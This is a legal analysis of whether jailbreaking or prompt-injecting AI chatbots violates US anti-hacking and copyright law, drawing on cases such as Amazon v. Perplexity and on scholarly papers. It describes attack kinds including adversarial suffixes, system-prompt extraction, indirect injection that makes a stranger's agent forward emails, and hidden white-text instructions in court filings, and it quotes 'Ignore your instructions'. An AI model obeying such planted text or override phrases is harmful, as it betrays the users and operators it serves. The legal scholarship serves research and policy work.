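The spyware company NSO Group used WhatsApp to infect phones. Anyone can install WhatsApp and send messages through its servers. NSO studied the app's code and built a modified version, which sent specially made messages that installed NSO's Pegasus spyware on the recipients' phones. WhatsApp counted about 1,400 targets in 2019 and sued. NSO accepted that its messages had led to the installation of Pegasus and that information from the phones had come back through WhatsApp's servers, but argued that its messages had passed through those servers like anyone else's.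 In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the federal district court in northern California ruled in *WhatsApp v. NSO* that NSO had exceeded its authorised access and so violated the CFAA. A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025, which Hamilton later cut to about $4 million.

Kane and NSO differ in what their exploits gave them access to. Kane got an undeserved payout from the machine in front of him, while NSO got into other people's phones, much as Morris had got into other people's computers. Neither the maker's intent nor the openness of the service distinguishes the two cases, since both exploits were unintended and both services were open to the people who exploited them. The difference in access is also the best way to reconcile *Morris* with *Van Buren*: exploiting a bug is unauthorised access when it lets someone through a gate, not merely because the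 maker did not intend it. However, one trial court's ruling and an abandoned charge cannot establish this as a general rule, and a prompt to an AI system resembles both Kane's button presses and NSO's messages in some ways.

### Revoked permission

Permission can also end. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered its users' information from several social networks. In December 2008 it invited users to click a button to promote the site to their Facebook friends, and more than 60,000 emails went out, according to Midpage's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures*. Facebook sent Power a written demand to stop (a cease-and-desist letter) and blocked its IP addresses. Power got around the blocks and kept copying data.

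Power had its users' consent to use their accounts. On appeal in the same case, the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016) held that this consent was not enough once Facebook had explicitly revoked permission. After that, neither "technological gamesmanship" nor recruiting somebody else to help gain access would excuse Power. But the court also said that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", cannot create liability under the CFAA. Liability can therefore depend on whether a company has told a particular party to stay out or has only set rules for everyone.

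The same court had applied the idea to Nosal a week earlier. After Korn/Ferry revoked his login, he used his former assistant's password to get into its system. This time the court upheld his conviction, as Fenwick's *The Ninth Circuit Holds That Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease* recounts. That result fits *Van Buren* well, because the system required a password and Korn/Ferry had revoked Nosal's. *Power Ventures* fits less well, because Facebook's letter was not a technical barrier, although its address blocks were. LinkedIn's letter to hiQ did not make its public pages off limits, because viewing them required no permission that LinkedIn could revoke.

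In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit had a chance to reconsider revocation but decided the appeal on another ground. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity continued, and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon's refusal counted even if its customers had allowed the assistant into their accounts (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

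The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. It noted that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. On those facts, the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is a tool. If Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, it did not matter whether it had permission to do so. Ropes & Gray emphasise that the result might differ if the company's own servers contacted Amazon.

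*Power Ventures* therefore still stands. The judges distinguished it, partly because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on authorisation. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the result but noted that it was not the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the ruling stayed in place. The case continues in the district court.

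The decision may help people who build research tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, told the Ninth Circuit that journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and similar tools that rely on volunteers' accounts. If such a tool works entirely through a volunteer's browser, its maker can now argue that only the volunteer accesses the platform. The decision is less reassuring for the volunteer, because although the court worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, it did not rule that users are immune. A researcher who types prompts into a chatbot is in the same position as the volunteer, because they are plainly its user, whoever wrote the software.

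### State anti-hacking laws

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and some cover more than the CFAA. California's matters most to AI testers because OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based there. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code forbids knowingly accessing a computer and, without permission, taking, copying or using its data. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that the access need not be unauthorised. An employee with a valid login who copies data against the employer's wishes can therefore violate section 502 without violating the CFAA as interpreted in *Nosal* and *Van Buren*.

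California's definition of access is also broader. It includes instructing a computer and causing output from it, which every chatbot user does. A company suing under section 502 must show some damage or loss, but the amount need not reach $5,000, and the company can ask for its lawyers' fees and sometimes punitive damages. This breadth did not help Amazon, whose section 502 claim looked likely to fail for the same reason as its federal claim. It might help an AI company against a tester who had clearly used its computers. The hard question would then be whether the tester took or used data "without permission", and the company would point to its terms.

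Washington State's law is much more favourable to researchers. Its 2016 cybercrime act defines access "without authorization" as getting around technical barriers designed to keep people out. The definition excludes breaches of terms of service and "white hat security research". The act describes such research in nearly the same words the Justice Department later used for good-faith research. This research exception applies only to charges under Washington's law.

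State officials can also interpret their anti-hacking laws broadly. In 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* discovered that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of its pages, which any browser can display. The newspaper told the state and delayed its story until the state had removed the pages. Governor Mike Parson nevertheless called the reporter a hacker and demanded a prosecution. The reporter faced possible charges for four months, until the county prosecutor declined to bring them in February 2022.

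### The researcher who comes back after a ban

Case 5, in which a banned researcher returns under a false name, is the closest of the five to *Power Ventures*. The company would argue that its ban explicitly revoked the researcher's permission and that using a false name was the kind of gamesmanship the Ninth Circuit refused to excuse. The chatbot's answers are information from a protected computer. If a court agrees that the researcher had no permission, every element of section 1030(a)(2)(C) is met, no matter how useful the research is.

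The researcher has some good replies. The company lets almost anyone sign up, and its own system issued the new login, whereas Nosal used somebody else's password. If authentication is the test, the researcher can argue that the login gave them authorised access. The company will answer that they got the login only by lying about who they were.

The false name should not by itself turn the new account into hacking either. Barrett thought it absurd to criminalise using a pseudonym on Facebook, and Bates would not criminalise creating fictitious profiles on job sites. But neither of them was considering someone whom the site had already banned.

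The researcher's best reply may depend on the wording of the ban. Facebook wrote to Power directly and blocked its IP addresses. Many account suspensions come with only an automatic notice that the account has broken a policy. Such a notice closes the account but does not clearly ban the person from returning. If the company writes to the researcher by name, withdraws all permission to use its services and blocks the researcher's payment card, a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably find any further access unauthorised. It is unclear whether a court would find the same after an automatic notice alone. Midjourney's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses put the artist who was testing its image generator nearer to Power's position than a simple suspension would have.

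Borrowing a colleague's account would not solve the problem, because *Power Ventures* also rules out enlisting someone else to help with access. Using a version of the chatbot open to anyone without a login would be safer under *hiQ*, at least under the CFAA.

The difference between having no authorisation and exceeding it also matters in practice for a banned researcher. A researcher who returns without authorisation and causes damage and loss can commit the offence in section 1030(a)(5)(C) even if the damage was an accident, whereas an ordinary customer who accidentally disrupts a service during a test does not commit it.

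## Whether a prompt can be unauthorised access

The researcher in Case 5 has lost permission to use the service, but most testers still have valid accounts and have not been told to leave. If they commit a hacking offence, it is through what they type. No US court appears to have decided whether a prompt alone can be unauthorised access. The nearest decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), on Perplexity's shopping assistant, in which the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. Legal scholars have had to argue from older cases, and they disagree.

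### Fooling a classifier

Lawyers were discussing a version of this question before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Ryan Calo and co-authors published *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, which examined three kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* extended the analysis to eight in 2020, mostly for an attacker with an ordinary paid account who sends queries and reads the answers. Because appeals courts disagreed at the time, it gave two verdicts on access for each attack. On the narrow reading, a customer had to get past a technological barrier to commit the offence. On the broad reading, breaking the terms of service could be enough. These are five of the eight:

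| Attack | What the attacker does | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence, (a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the system misjudges it | No | No | No |
| Membership inference | Works out from the answers whether someone's record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | Gets the system to do a task its maker never intended | No | Yes | Yes |
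| Poisoning | Corrupts the data from which the system learns | No | Possible | Yes |
| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary bug in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court adopted something close to the narrow reading, as the paper had predicted. On that reading, a customer who only fools the system has not broken into it. One of the paper's examples of evasion closely resembles a jailbreak. Researchers added harmless code from a gaming repository to ransomware, and Cylance's antivirus classifier classified the result as benign. The paper found no offence in attacks of this kind, even though an antivirus classifier is meant to stop ransomware much as a safety filter is meant to stop dangerous requests. The comparison is imperfect because the antivirus classifier was not withholding information from the attacker.

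### Kilovaty's case for liability

The law professor Ido Kilovaty thinks that defeating a safety filter is hacking. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Under *Van Buren*, a person lacks authorisation for a part of a computer system if a technological gate keeps them out of it.
2. A chatbot's content restrictions are a gate of this kind, because they are code that stops users from getting certain material.
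3. Getting past them with a prompt resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that is already illegal.
4. The text that the model then produces is information obtained from a protected computer.
5. Someone who engineers a prompt for this purpose acts intentionally.

The essay mostly calls the offence access "without authorization". *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) calls it access in excess of authorisation, because the attacker reaches parts of the AI that its developers did not open to users. The later version fits a tester with a valid account much better.

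Most of the argument depends on the claim that a filter is a gate. To support it, Kilovaty restates the Supreme Court's test as whether code prevents a user from "performing a certain action or accessing data". Only the part about accessing data comes from *Van Buren*. Justice Barrett's examples of places behind a gate were files, folders and databases. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to hotwire a car limits what the chatbot does, but doesn't block the user from any such place.

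A filter also differs from a password in that it reacts to what a user asks rather than establishing who the user is. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu draws a similar distinction about Amazon's attempts to block Perplexity's shopping assistant. The customers' logins remained valid and Amazon objected only to their software, so Wu calls the block "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". That phrase also fairly describes many safety filters, which enforce a usage policy against people who are entitled to use the system.

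Kilovaty anticipates part of this objection and admits that Kerr's distinction between real barriers and speed bumps is hard to apply to generative AI. If the distinction depends on a filter's strength, a filter that fails at the third rewording of a prompt is a speed bump, and one that survives ten thousand attempts may be a barrier. But a tester is often trying to find out how strong the filter is, so they would learn whether the test was a crime only from its result. The answer could also change whenever the company updated the model.

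Kilovaty suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorisation that gives more weight to the user's state of mind and the nature of the content. The examples are malicious code, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. This would be a different law from the CFAA, which has no element concerning how dangerous the information is. Kilovaty concedes that the felony threshold depends on what the information is worth, and instructions for a bomb may have no market value. If a filter counts as a gate, a student who rewords a blocked question about vaccines has gone through it just as a bomb-maker has. Kilovaty would have prosecutors concentrate on the harmful cases, but the student would still be guilty of a federal crime, and companies would still be free to sue.

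The claims about information and intent are stronger. Reading information counts as obtaining it, and Kilovaty sees little difference between stored text and text that the model generates in response to a prompt. The information claim is harder to apply to a user with an account, because the definition of exceeding authorised access covers only information "in the computer". A phone number that the model has memorised is arguably in the computer before anyone asks for it, but a social media post that the model has just written is not.

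On intent, Kilovaty describes an experiment in which a chatbot refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving, then complied after researchers added a string of letters and symbols, known as an adversarial suffix, to the request. Nobody types such a string by accident, so its use is evidence that the researcher meant to defeat the filter. A careful researcher's notes would help to show the same intent, even as they helped to show good faith to a prosecutor. But they would not show that the researcher meant to enter a forbidden part of the computer, which is harder to prove if nobody knows which parts are forbidden.

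### The analogy with SQL injection

Kilovaty argues that the law should treat prompt injection the same way as SQL injection, which Kerr has called "unauthorized and illegal". SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A badly built website puts whatever a visitor types into a search box into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a search term, the database may execute it and return other customers' records. Kilovaty considers prompt injection similar because both attacks get a system to do something that its code would normally restrict.

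A defence lawyer could argue that a language model has no gate for a prompt to bypass because, as David C points out, the model does not separate instructions from data. But the same argument would excuse attacks on vulnerable websites. Those attacks work because the website also fails to separate commands from data, and a visitor who exploits that failure still obtains other people's records.

A better reply is to look at Kerr's reasons, which Khanna quotes in *Ignore Prior Instructions*. Kerr argued that SQL injection is contrary to the browser's "intended function" and violates shared norms about the proper way to get information from a server. He wrote this in 2016, five years before *Van Buren*, and the phrase about intended function goes back to the *Morris* worm case. Nobody is supposed to type database commands into a search box, but a chat box is meant for ordinary sentences, even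 ones the company dislikes.

The two attacks can also reach different things. SQL injection typically reaches stored records, and the Supreme Court has given databases as an example of an area that can be off limits. The analogy is very good when a prompt makes a product query its customer database and print somebody else's order. It fails when the prompt makes a model compose a recipe, because the attacker has not reached anything the company was storing for someone else.

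The history of SQL injection also suggests that attackers should not bear all the responsibility. Khanna notes that in 2003 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Guess, Inc. over the company's failure to protect customers against such attacks.

### What the areas of a language model are

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney for the machine-learning conference ICML, is more cautious. The three, who also co-wrote the 2020 study, find a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when the tester acts in good faith. They are confident about liability only for people with no permission to use the system, such as someone who bypasses a login to reach the model. They consider liability far less certain for someone with an account.

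The uncertainty comes from the word "areas". *Van Buren* makes liability for people with accounts depend on which areas of the computer are closed to them, and Siva Kumar and colleagues ask what an area would be in a language model. The box where the customer types is plainly open, but the system prompt, the underlying model or its training data might be a separate area. If the model is a separate area, a customer who uses the open box to extract confidential training data from it has exceeded their access.

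Siva Kumar and colleagues find two readings in the Supreme Court's opinion. In one passage, Barrett described the offence as *entering* an area the person is not authorised to access. A customer who only types into the permitted box has not entered any other area. They compare this customer to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which is wrong but does not involve entering the house.

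In another passage, Barrett wrote of a person who *obtains* information located in areas that are off limits. This could cover the thief at the door, who now has information from inside the house. It is also unclear whether only a login check can put an area off limits, or whether a simple safety filter or even a clause in the terms of service is enough. Read most broadly, the passage would make any jailbreak that produces forbidden information a violation.

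In favour of the obtaining reading, the passage states the Court's conclusion and the statute itself uses the word "obtain". But the widest version omits Barrett's reference to information *located in* particular areas, so a court still has to identify a place where the information was. That is difficult to do with a model. The original training files stay on the company's machines, where the customer cannot reach them. The model contains numbers adjusted by training, and the same numbers produce every answer, permitted or forbidden, so treating the whole model as off-limits would make every prompt unauthorised access.

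Siva Kumar and colleagues also suggest that a model might just be a powerful database with no separate areas inside it, and that this would widen liability. But if unauthorised access means entering an area without permission, the lack of separate areas seems to narrow liability, because a customer with permission to use the only area has no other area to enter.

The August 2026 decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant came after the 2024 paper and gives testers some help. The Ninth Circuit defined access as entering a computer or a part of it, which fits the entering reading. This does not settle the question, because the judges were deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, and a chatbot's customer clearly does access the company's. The court's use of the rule of lenity may matter more. Under this rule, judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour,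 and the Ninth Circuit applies it to civil suits under the CFAA too. If "areas" really can be read in two ways, a court following this approach should choose the reading that makes fewer people criminals.

### Damage and loss

The damage offence in section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not depend on which areas of a computer a person accesses. Siva Kumar and colleagues think a prompt counts as a "program, information, code, or command", because one court defined these terms as anything "that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

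Most prompts will not cause damage, because courts generally agree that leaking information is not damage by itself. But in *Pulte Homes*, the Sixth Circuit found that a union's mass campaign had caused damage because it reduced a company's ability to send and receive calls and emails. By that standard, a prompt that crashes a chatbot or slows it down for other customers causes damage, and one that has a lasting effect on what the chatbot tells them might too.

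Getting a system to do an unwelcome task is harder to classify. The 2020 study treated reprogramming as damage, giving the example of someone who makes a photo service's image classifier solve CAPTCHAs. If that is right, a customer who gets a shop's bot to write a sonnet has arguably damaged it. The 2024 paper says more cautiously that repurposing a system could be damage if it also affects other users. This is the better view, because a system that works normally for the next customer has not lost any integrity or availability. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that even when later outputs change, it may be difficult to prove that a particular prompt was the cause, since models can develop unplanned behaviour.

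A company that sues over a jailbreak will usually have to rely on the access offence and prove its loss. The trial judge in the Amazon case accepted as loss the many hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block the assistant. An AI company would likewise claim for a week its engineers spent repairing a filter. The Ninth Circuit declined to say whether such costs count. If they do, a researcher who finds a serious flaw faces a stronger claim than one who finds a trivial flaw, because the serious flaw takes longer to fix.

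### Text planted for someone else's system

Siva Kumar and colleagues see two further obstacles to liability for access when the injection is indirect. The innocent user's system does the accessing, and that user does not intend anything improper. Khanna calls this a gap in the law because the attacker only writes text where they are allowed to, and the agent then opens only what its user has allowed it to open, so nobody bypasses a restriction on access. Khanna wants Congress to close the gap by extending "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's objectives.

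The gap may be narrower than this suggests. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as the user's tool, but it expressly left open whether a company could control an assistant in a way that meant the company itself gained access. A prosecutor could use that open question against an attacker. If an agent is a tool, someone who takes it over from its owner is using a tool to get into the owner's accounts. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider a similar theory, in which the innocent user is a conduit, but they call it novel and say courts might not accept it.

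Kerr's work on shared passwords supports the prosecutor. Kerr (2026) argues in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that a person who borrows someone's login has authorisation only while acting as that person's agent. Wu applies the same principle to AI companies, which share the user's permission only while their software is running the user's "errand". The principle extends easily to attackers, though neither Kerr nor Wu is writing about them. An assistant that forwards its owner's emails to a stranger because of a planted sentence is running the stranger's errand, and the owner's permission does not cover that. WhatsApp's victory over the spyware maker NSO also shows that a court can hold an attacker responsible when the victims' own devices send the data out.

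The wording of California's anti-hacking law fits indirect injection better. The law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed", and planting text for an agent seems to cause access. This wording did not help Amazon because the court held the user responsible, but an attacker whose text overrides the user's wishes could not so easily blame the user.

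The damage offence also requires that the attacker "transmitted" the planted text. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which a company placed a cookie, a small tracking file, on a customer's computer, and a court treated this as a transmission. But an attacker who leaves text on a website waits for somebody else's software to collect it, and the innocent user of that software is arguably the one who transmits it.

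At least one court has punished the use of hidden AI instructions without relying on hacking law. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a Connecticut case in which Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed motions containing white text on a white background that told any AI reviewing them to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank spaces on the printed pages and used the court's rules and inherent powers to withdraw Elliott's right to file electronically. The case is only weak evidence of how the CFAA applies, since Elliott was trying to deceive a court and not to obtain data. But it shows that a tester who plants text may face sanctions even where no hacking offence applies.

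### Prompts as speech

A prompt in plain English is also speech, so a defendant might have a First Amendment argument. US courts have held that even computer source code has some constitutional protection, although they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. Siva Kumar and colleagues expect a court to apply at least intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They doubt that a damage claim based on a sentence like "Ignore your instructions" would pass that test.

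The closest case they found is *MBTA v. Anderson*. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students who planned to give a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk would transmit "information" that could damage its computers. At a hearing, the judge thought this reading was probably wrong, because the statute lists "information" alongside "program", "code" and "command", which suggests that it means something technical. The case then settled, so there is no written opinion on the point.

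The students have a much better claim to First Amendment protection than someone typing a prompt, because they were addressing an audience, while a tester is trying to make a machine do something. The Second Circuit has denied protection to a program's cues when its sellers told users to follow them mechanically, and a prosecutor would argue that a model follows a prompt in much the same way. Nobody thinks the First Amendment protects typing a stolen password into a login page, even if the password is an English word. The defence is weakest when the prompt causes real damage, because the government can then say that it is punishing the damage and not the words.

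The First Amendment is more useful as a reason to interpret the CFAA narrowly. When a statute has two plausible meanings and one raises serious constitutional doubts, courts prefer the other. A judge who is unsure whether "command" includes an English sentence, or whether a safety filter counts as a gate, could avoid the constitutional question by choosing the narrower reading.

### The arguments in Cases 1 to 4

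In Case 1, where a paying customer gets a chatbot to give forbidden content, the company would argue that it built a technical barrier to prevent this, that the researcher deliberately defeated it, and that the resulting text was off limits. The researcher would answer that the model composed the text in reply to a message the researcher was entitled to send, so the text was not in any closed area. The researcher has the better argument. On the entering reading there is no violation, and even on the obtaining reading the company has to say where the information was located. The test does not damage anything unless it disrupts the service or changes what other customers get.

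The company has a stronger argument in Case 2, because a system prompt exists as a definite text before the researcher asks for it. The company stores it on its own servers and does not let customers open the file. That may be enough for unauthorised access on the obtaining reading. The researcher's best answer is that they never opened the file. The company itself adds the prompt to every conversation, and its product output the text on request. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, expect defendants to add that an interface open to the public cannot be a closed gate. OpenEvidence reframed its suit against Doximity around unauthorised access, which might have tested these arguments, but the parties went to mediation. A narrow reading favours the researcher here too, though less clearly than in Case 1.

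Case 3 covers two situations. If the model reproduces personal data memorised in training, the researcher can rely on the 2020 study, which found that, on the narrow reading, attackers commit no access offence if they only draw inferences from a system's answers. The company would reply that a word-for-word copy of somebody's address is more than an inference, and that nobody gave customers permission to have it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the result probably depends on which reading of *Van Buren* the court adopts.

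Retrieving another user's data carries much more legal risk for the researcher. A conversation stored in someone else's account is behind that person's login, so it is in a closed area under almost any definition. A prompt that makes the product fetch it closely resembles SQL injection. The researcher's best defence is that the first leak was an accident, since the CFAA covers only intentional access. That defence no longer works once the researcher recognises the data as someone else's and repeats the prompt to get more.

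The first half of Case 4, in which the researcher plants text for an agent on their own test account, is close to Case 1. The researcher is both the attacker and the user, and has permission to see everything in the account. The company could object only if the agent went beyond the account, for example into files on the company's servers.

When the researcher plants the same text for a stranger's agent, the defence would be that the stranger's own software, not the researcher, accessed the inbox, and that under the rule of lenity a court should not stretch the statute to cover this. The prosecutor would reply that the researcher took over the stranger's tool and used it to open a private inbox. If the agent sent the researcher the contents of the inbox, a court would have strong reasons to accept the prosecutor's theory, even if it is novel, because the result is so close to an ordinary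 break-in. If the planted text made the agent delete the stranger's files, the researcher could also face the damage offence without any dispute about access. If it only made the agent display a harmless word to its user, the researcher would have obtained no information and caused no obvious damage, so neither offence would fit well.

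## Copyright law's ban on breaking access controls

A tester who has committed no hacking offence can still face a claim under copyright law. Section 1201 of the DMCA, which Congress passed in 1998, makes it unlawful to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so the ban affects people who examine the software in cars and medical devices as well as people who copy films. Whether it also affects people who jailbreak chatbots depends largely on whether a safety filter counts as such a lock.

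### How the ban works

Under the main provision, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*).

To use this provision against a tester, a company would have to identify a copyrighted work, such as a program or an article, and show that a technological measure controlled access to it. Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password qualifies because the user has to supply information.

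Finally, the company would have to show that the tester circumvented the measure. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A company would say that "bypass" describes a jailbreak exactly. The tester's better reply is usually that what they bypassed did not control access to a copyrighted work.

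Section 1201 separately bans making, offering or otherwise trafficking in a tool that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. A researcher who bypasses an access control and then publishes the program used to do it may therefore violate both this ban and the ban on circumvention itself.

### The exceptions

Congress wrote several exceptions into the section, but none suits an outsider testing a hosted chatbot. One allows reverse engineering, but only to make programs work together. Another allows encryption research by someone who lawfully obtained the encrypted work and first tried in good faith to get permission. A third lets people disable a feature that secretly collects their personal information, if doing so has no other effect on access. The exception for security testing requires authorisation from the computer's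 owner or operator. The exceptions for encryption research and security testing also don't apply if the researcher violates the CFAA, so uncertainty about what that law prohibits makes these exceptions uncertain too.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is hampering lawful uses of some class of works, or probably will within the next three years. An exemption excuses only the act of circumvention and is no defence to a claim under the ban on tools.

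One of the current exemptions covers good-faith security research on computer programs. Besides its conditions on purpose, harm and use of the findings, it requires the researcher to work on a lawfully acquired device or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. Someone who downloads an open model and tests it on their own laptop can meet this requirement. A commercial chatbot runs on the company's servers, and an ordinary subscription hardly authorises tests that the company's terms forbid. Research on a hosted product therefore usually needs the company's consent to qualify for the exemption, even though it can be in good faith without that consent.

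### The 2024 petition on AI research

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes an attempt to fill this gap. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to research bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported the petition and asked that the exemption also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Supporters eventually settled on the term "trustworthiness research". They worried that the existing exemption might not cover such work because much of it does not concern security.

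A group of academics, several of whom had co-written the safe-harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues, described the obstacles to testing a model's filters. Companies may suspend researchers' accounts, refuse to sell them more usage, or change a model without notice during a study. The academics said that the risk of losing access might alone deter researchers who need their accounts for other work, and that the legal risk added to the problem.

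The head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the department and members of Congress also called for specific legal protection.

The opponents were the App Association, two bodies concerned with copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called the Joint Creators. They thought the proposal was far too broad, and a lawyer for the Joint Creators said it could cover "any computer under the sun". They also argued that its supporters had not identified any access control they needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot override.

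The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument. She called the research socially important and thought it would probably count as fair use, which is use of a copyrighted work that the law allows without permission. But she recommended refusing the exemption because she did not think Section 1201 was the obstacle to the research. A company that runs a hosted system can close a researcher's account even if the researcher has an exemption.

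She made this point with two of the supporters' own examples. In one study of jailbreaks, researchers left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of their main experiment because repeated failed attempts got their account suspended. Nothing indicated that they feared a copyright claim. The artist who tested Midjourney was banned twice, opened two more accounts, and finished the project. There was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened to sue under Section 1201.

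Perlmutter then went through the techniques that researchers had described:

- **New accounts.** A login system is a textbook access control, and hacking through one could violate Section 1201. But most district courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person had no permission to use them. Opening a new account after a ban therefore falls outside the section.
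- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often a customer can send requests. They do not require the customer to supply anything to gain access, only to hold back. Some researchers stay within the limits by adding delays, which OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do. Others change their internet address, and Perlmutter thought that this was probably not circumvention either.
- **Jailbreaks.** Filters, system prompts and safety training do not require information or a process before a user can get in, since a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass them. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the system in the same way as any other prompt. She thought adversarial suffixes were the closest thing to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even they qualified.

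She gave another reason for refusal that researchers might find reassuring. An unnecessary exemption could imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about jailbreaks that reveal a system prompt. NTIA considered these circumvention because the company trained the model not to disclose that text in ordinary operation. It supported an exemption without the condition about lawfully acquired devices or the operator's permission, a change Perlmutter thought would be a dramatic expansion.

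The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

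### What the Office's view is worth in court

An exemption would have been more valuable than the Register's favourable explanation for refusing one. Under the statute, the ban "shall not apply" to people whom an exemption covers, so a judge would have to respect it. The Register's view that jailbreaking is outside the ban is an interpretation of the statute, which a judge may find persuasive but does not have to follow. She also limited her findings to what was "likely" on "the record here", which she called thin in places.

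The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still welcomed the reasoning and thought that researchers threatened under Section 1201 might now have grounds to call the threats baseless. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote that assessment, had testified for the Hacking Policy Council, so he had some reason to present the outcome as a partial win. But the Center acknowledged that breaking encryption to study an AI product for bias probably remains unlawful, because the security exemption does not cover that purpose. The Office's view also does not protect anyone from a claim under the CFAA.

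The Register's analysis also covers only hosted systems. She set aside AI built into phones, televisions and other devices because supporters had given no examples of research on it. A researcher who opens up a smart speaker to study its model may have to bypass a conventional access control, and would then need the existing exemption.

### Robots.txt and bot detection

Two later rulings show how courts distinguish an access control from a mere request. Both cases involved companies collecting web content for AI products, and the judge in each was deciding whether the claim could proceed.

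In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher of Mashable and CNET complained that OpenAI's web crawler had ignored its robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the Section 1201 claim on December 15, 2025, in a ruling that the copyright lawyer Sookman quotes at length. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. He reasoned that a crawler can read the page without supplying any information or performing any process, so the file does not control access, and ignoring it is not circumvention. Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to disregard such files. Three days after the first ruling, Stein held that this made no difference, because the file works only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it.

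*Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) concerned a real barrier, Google's SearchGuard, which uses tests such as CAPTCHAs to keep automated programs away from Google's search results. Reddit alleged that SerpApi sold a tool that got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that the AI company Perplexity used it to collect Reddit posts from those results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the judge let most of the DMCA claims proceed. The judge rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard could not be controlling access to pages that any human could read, and compared the system to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other visitors.

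The judge also held that Reddit could sue over posts its users had written, because the statute allows a claim by "any person injured". But a California court rejected Google's own claim over SearchGuard because Google had not alleged the terms of its licences. Those terms mattered because a barrier has to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google does not own what appears in its search results.

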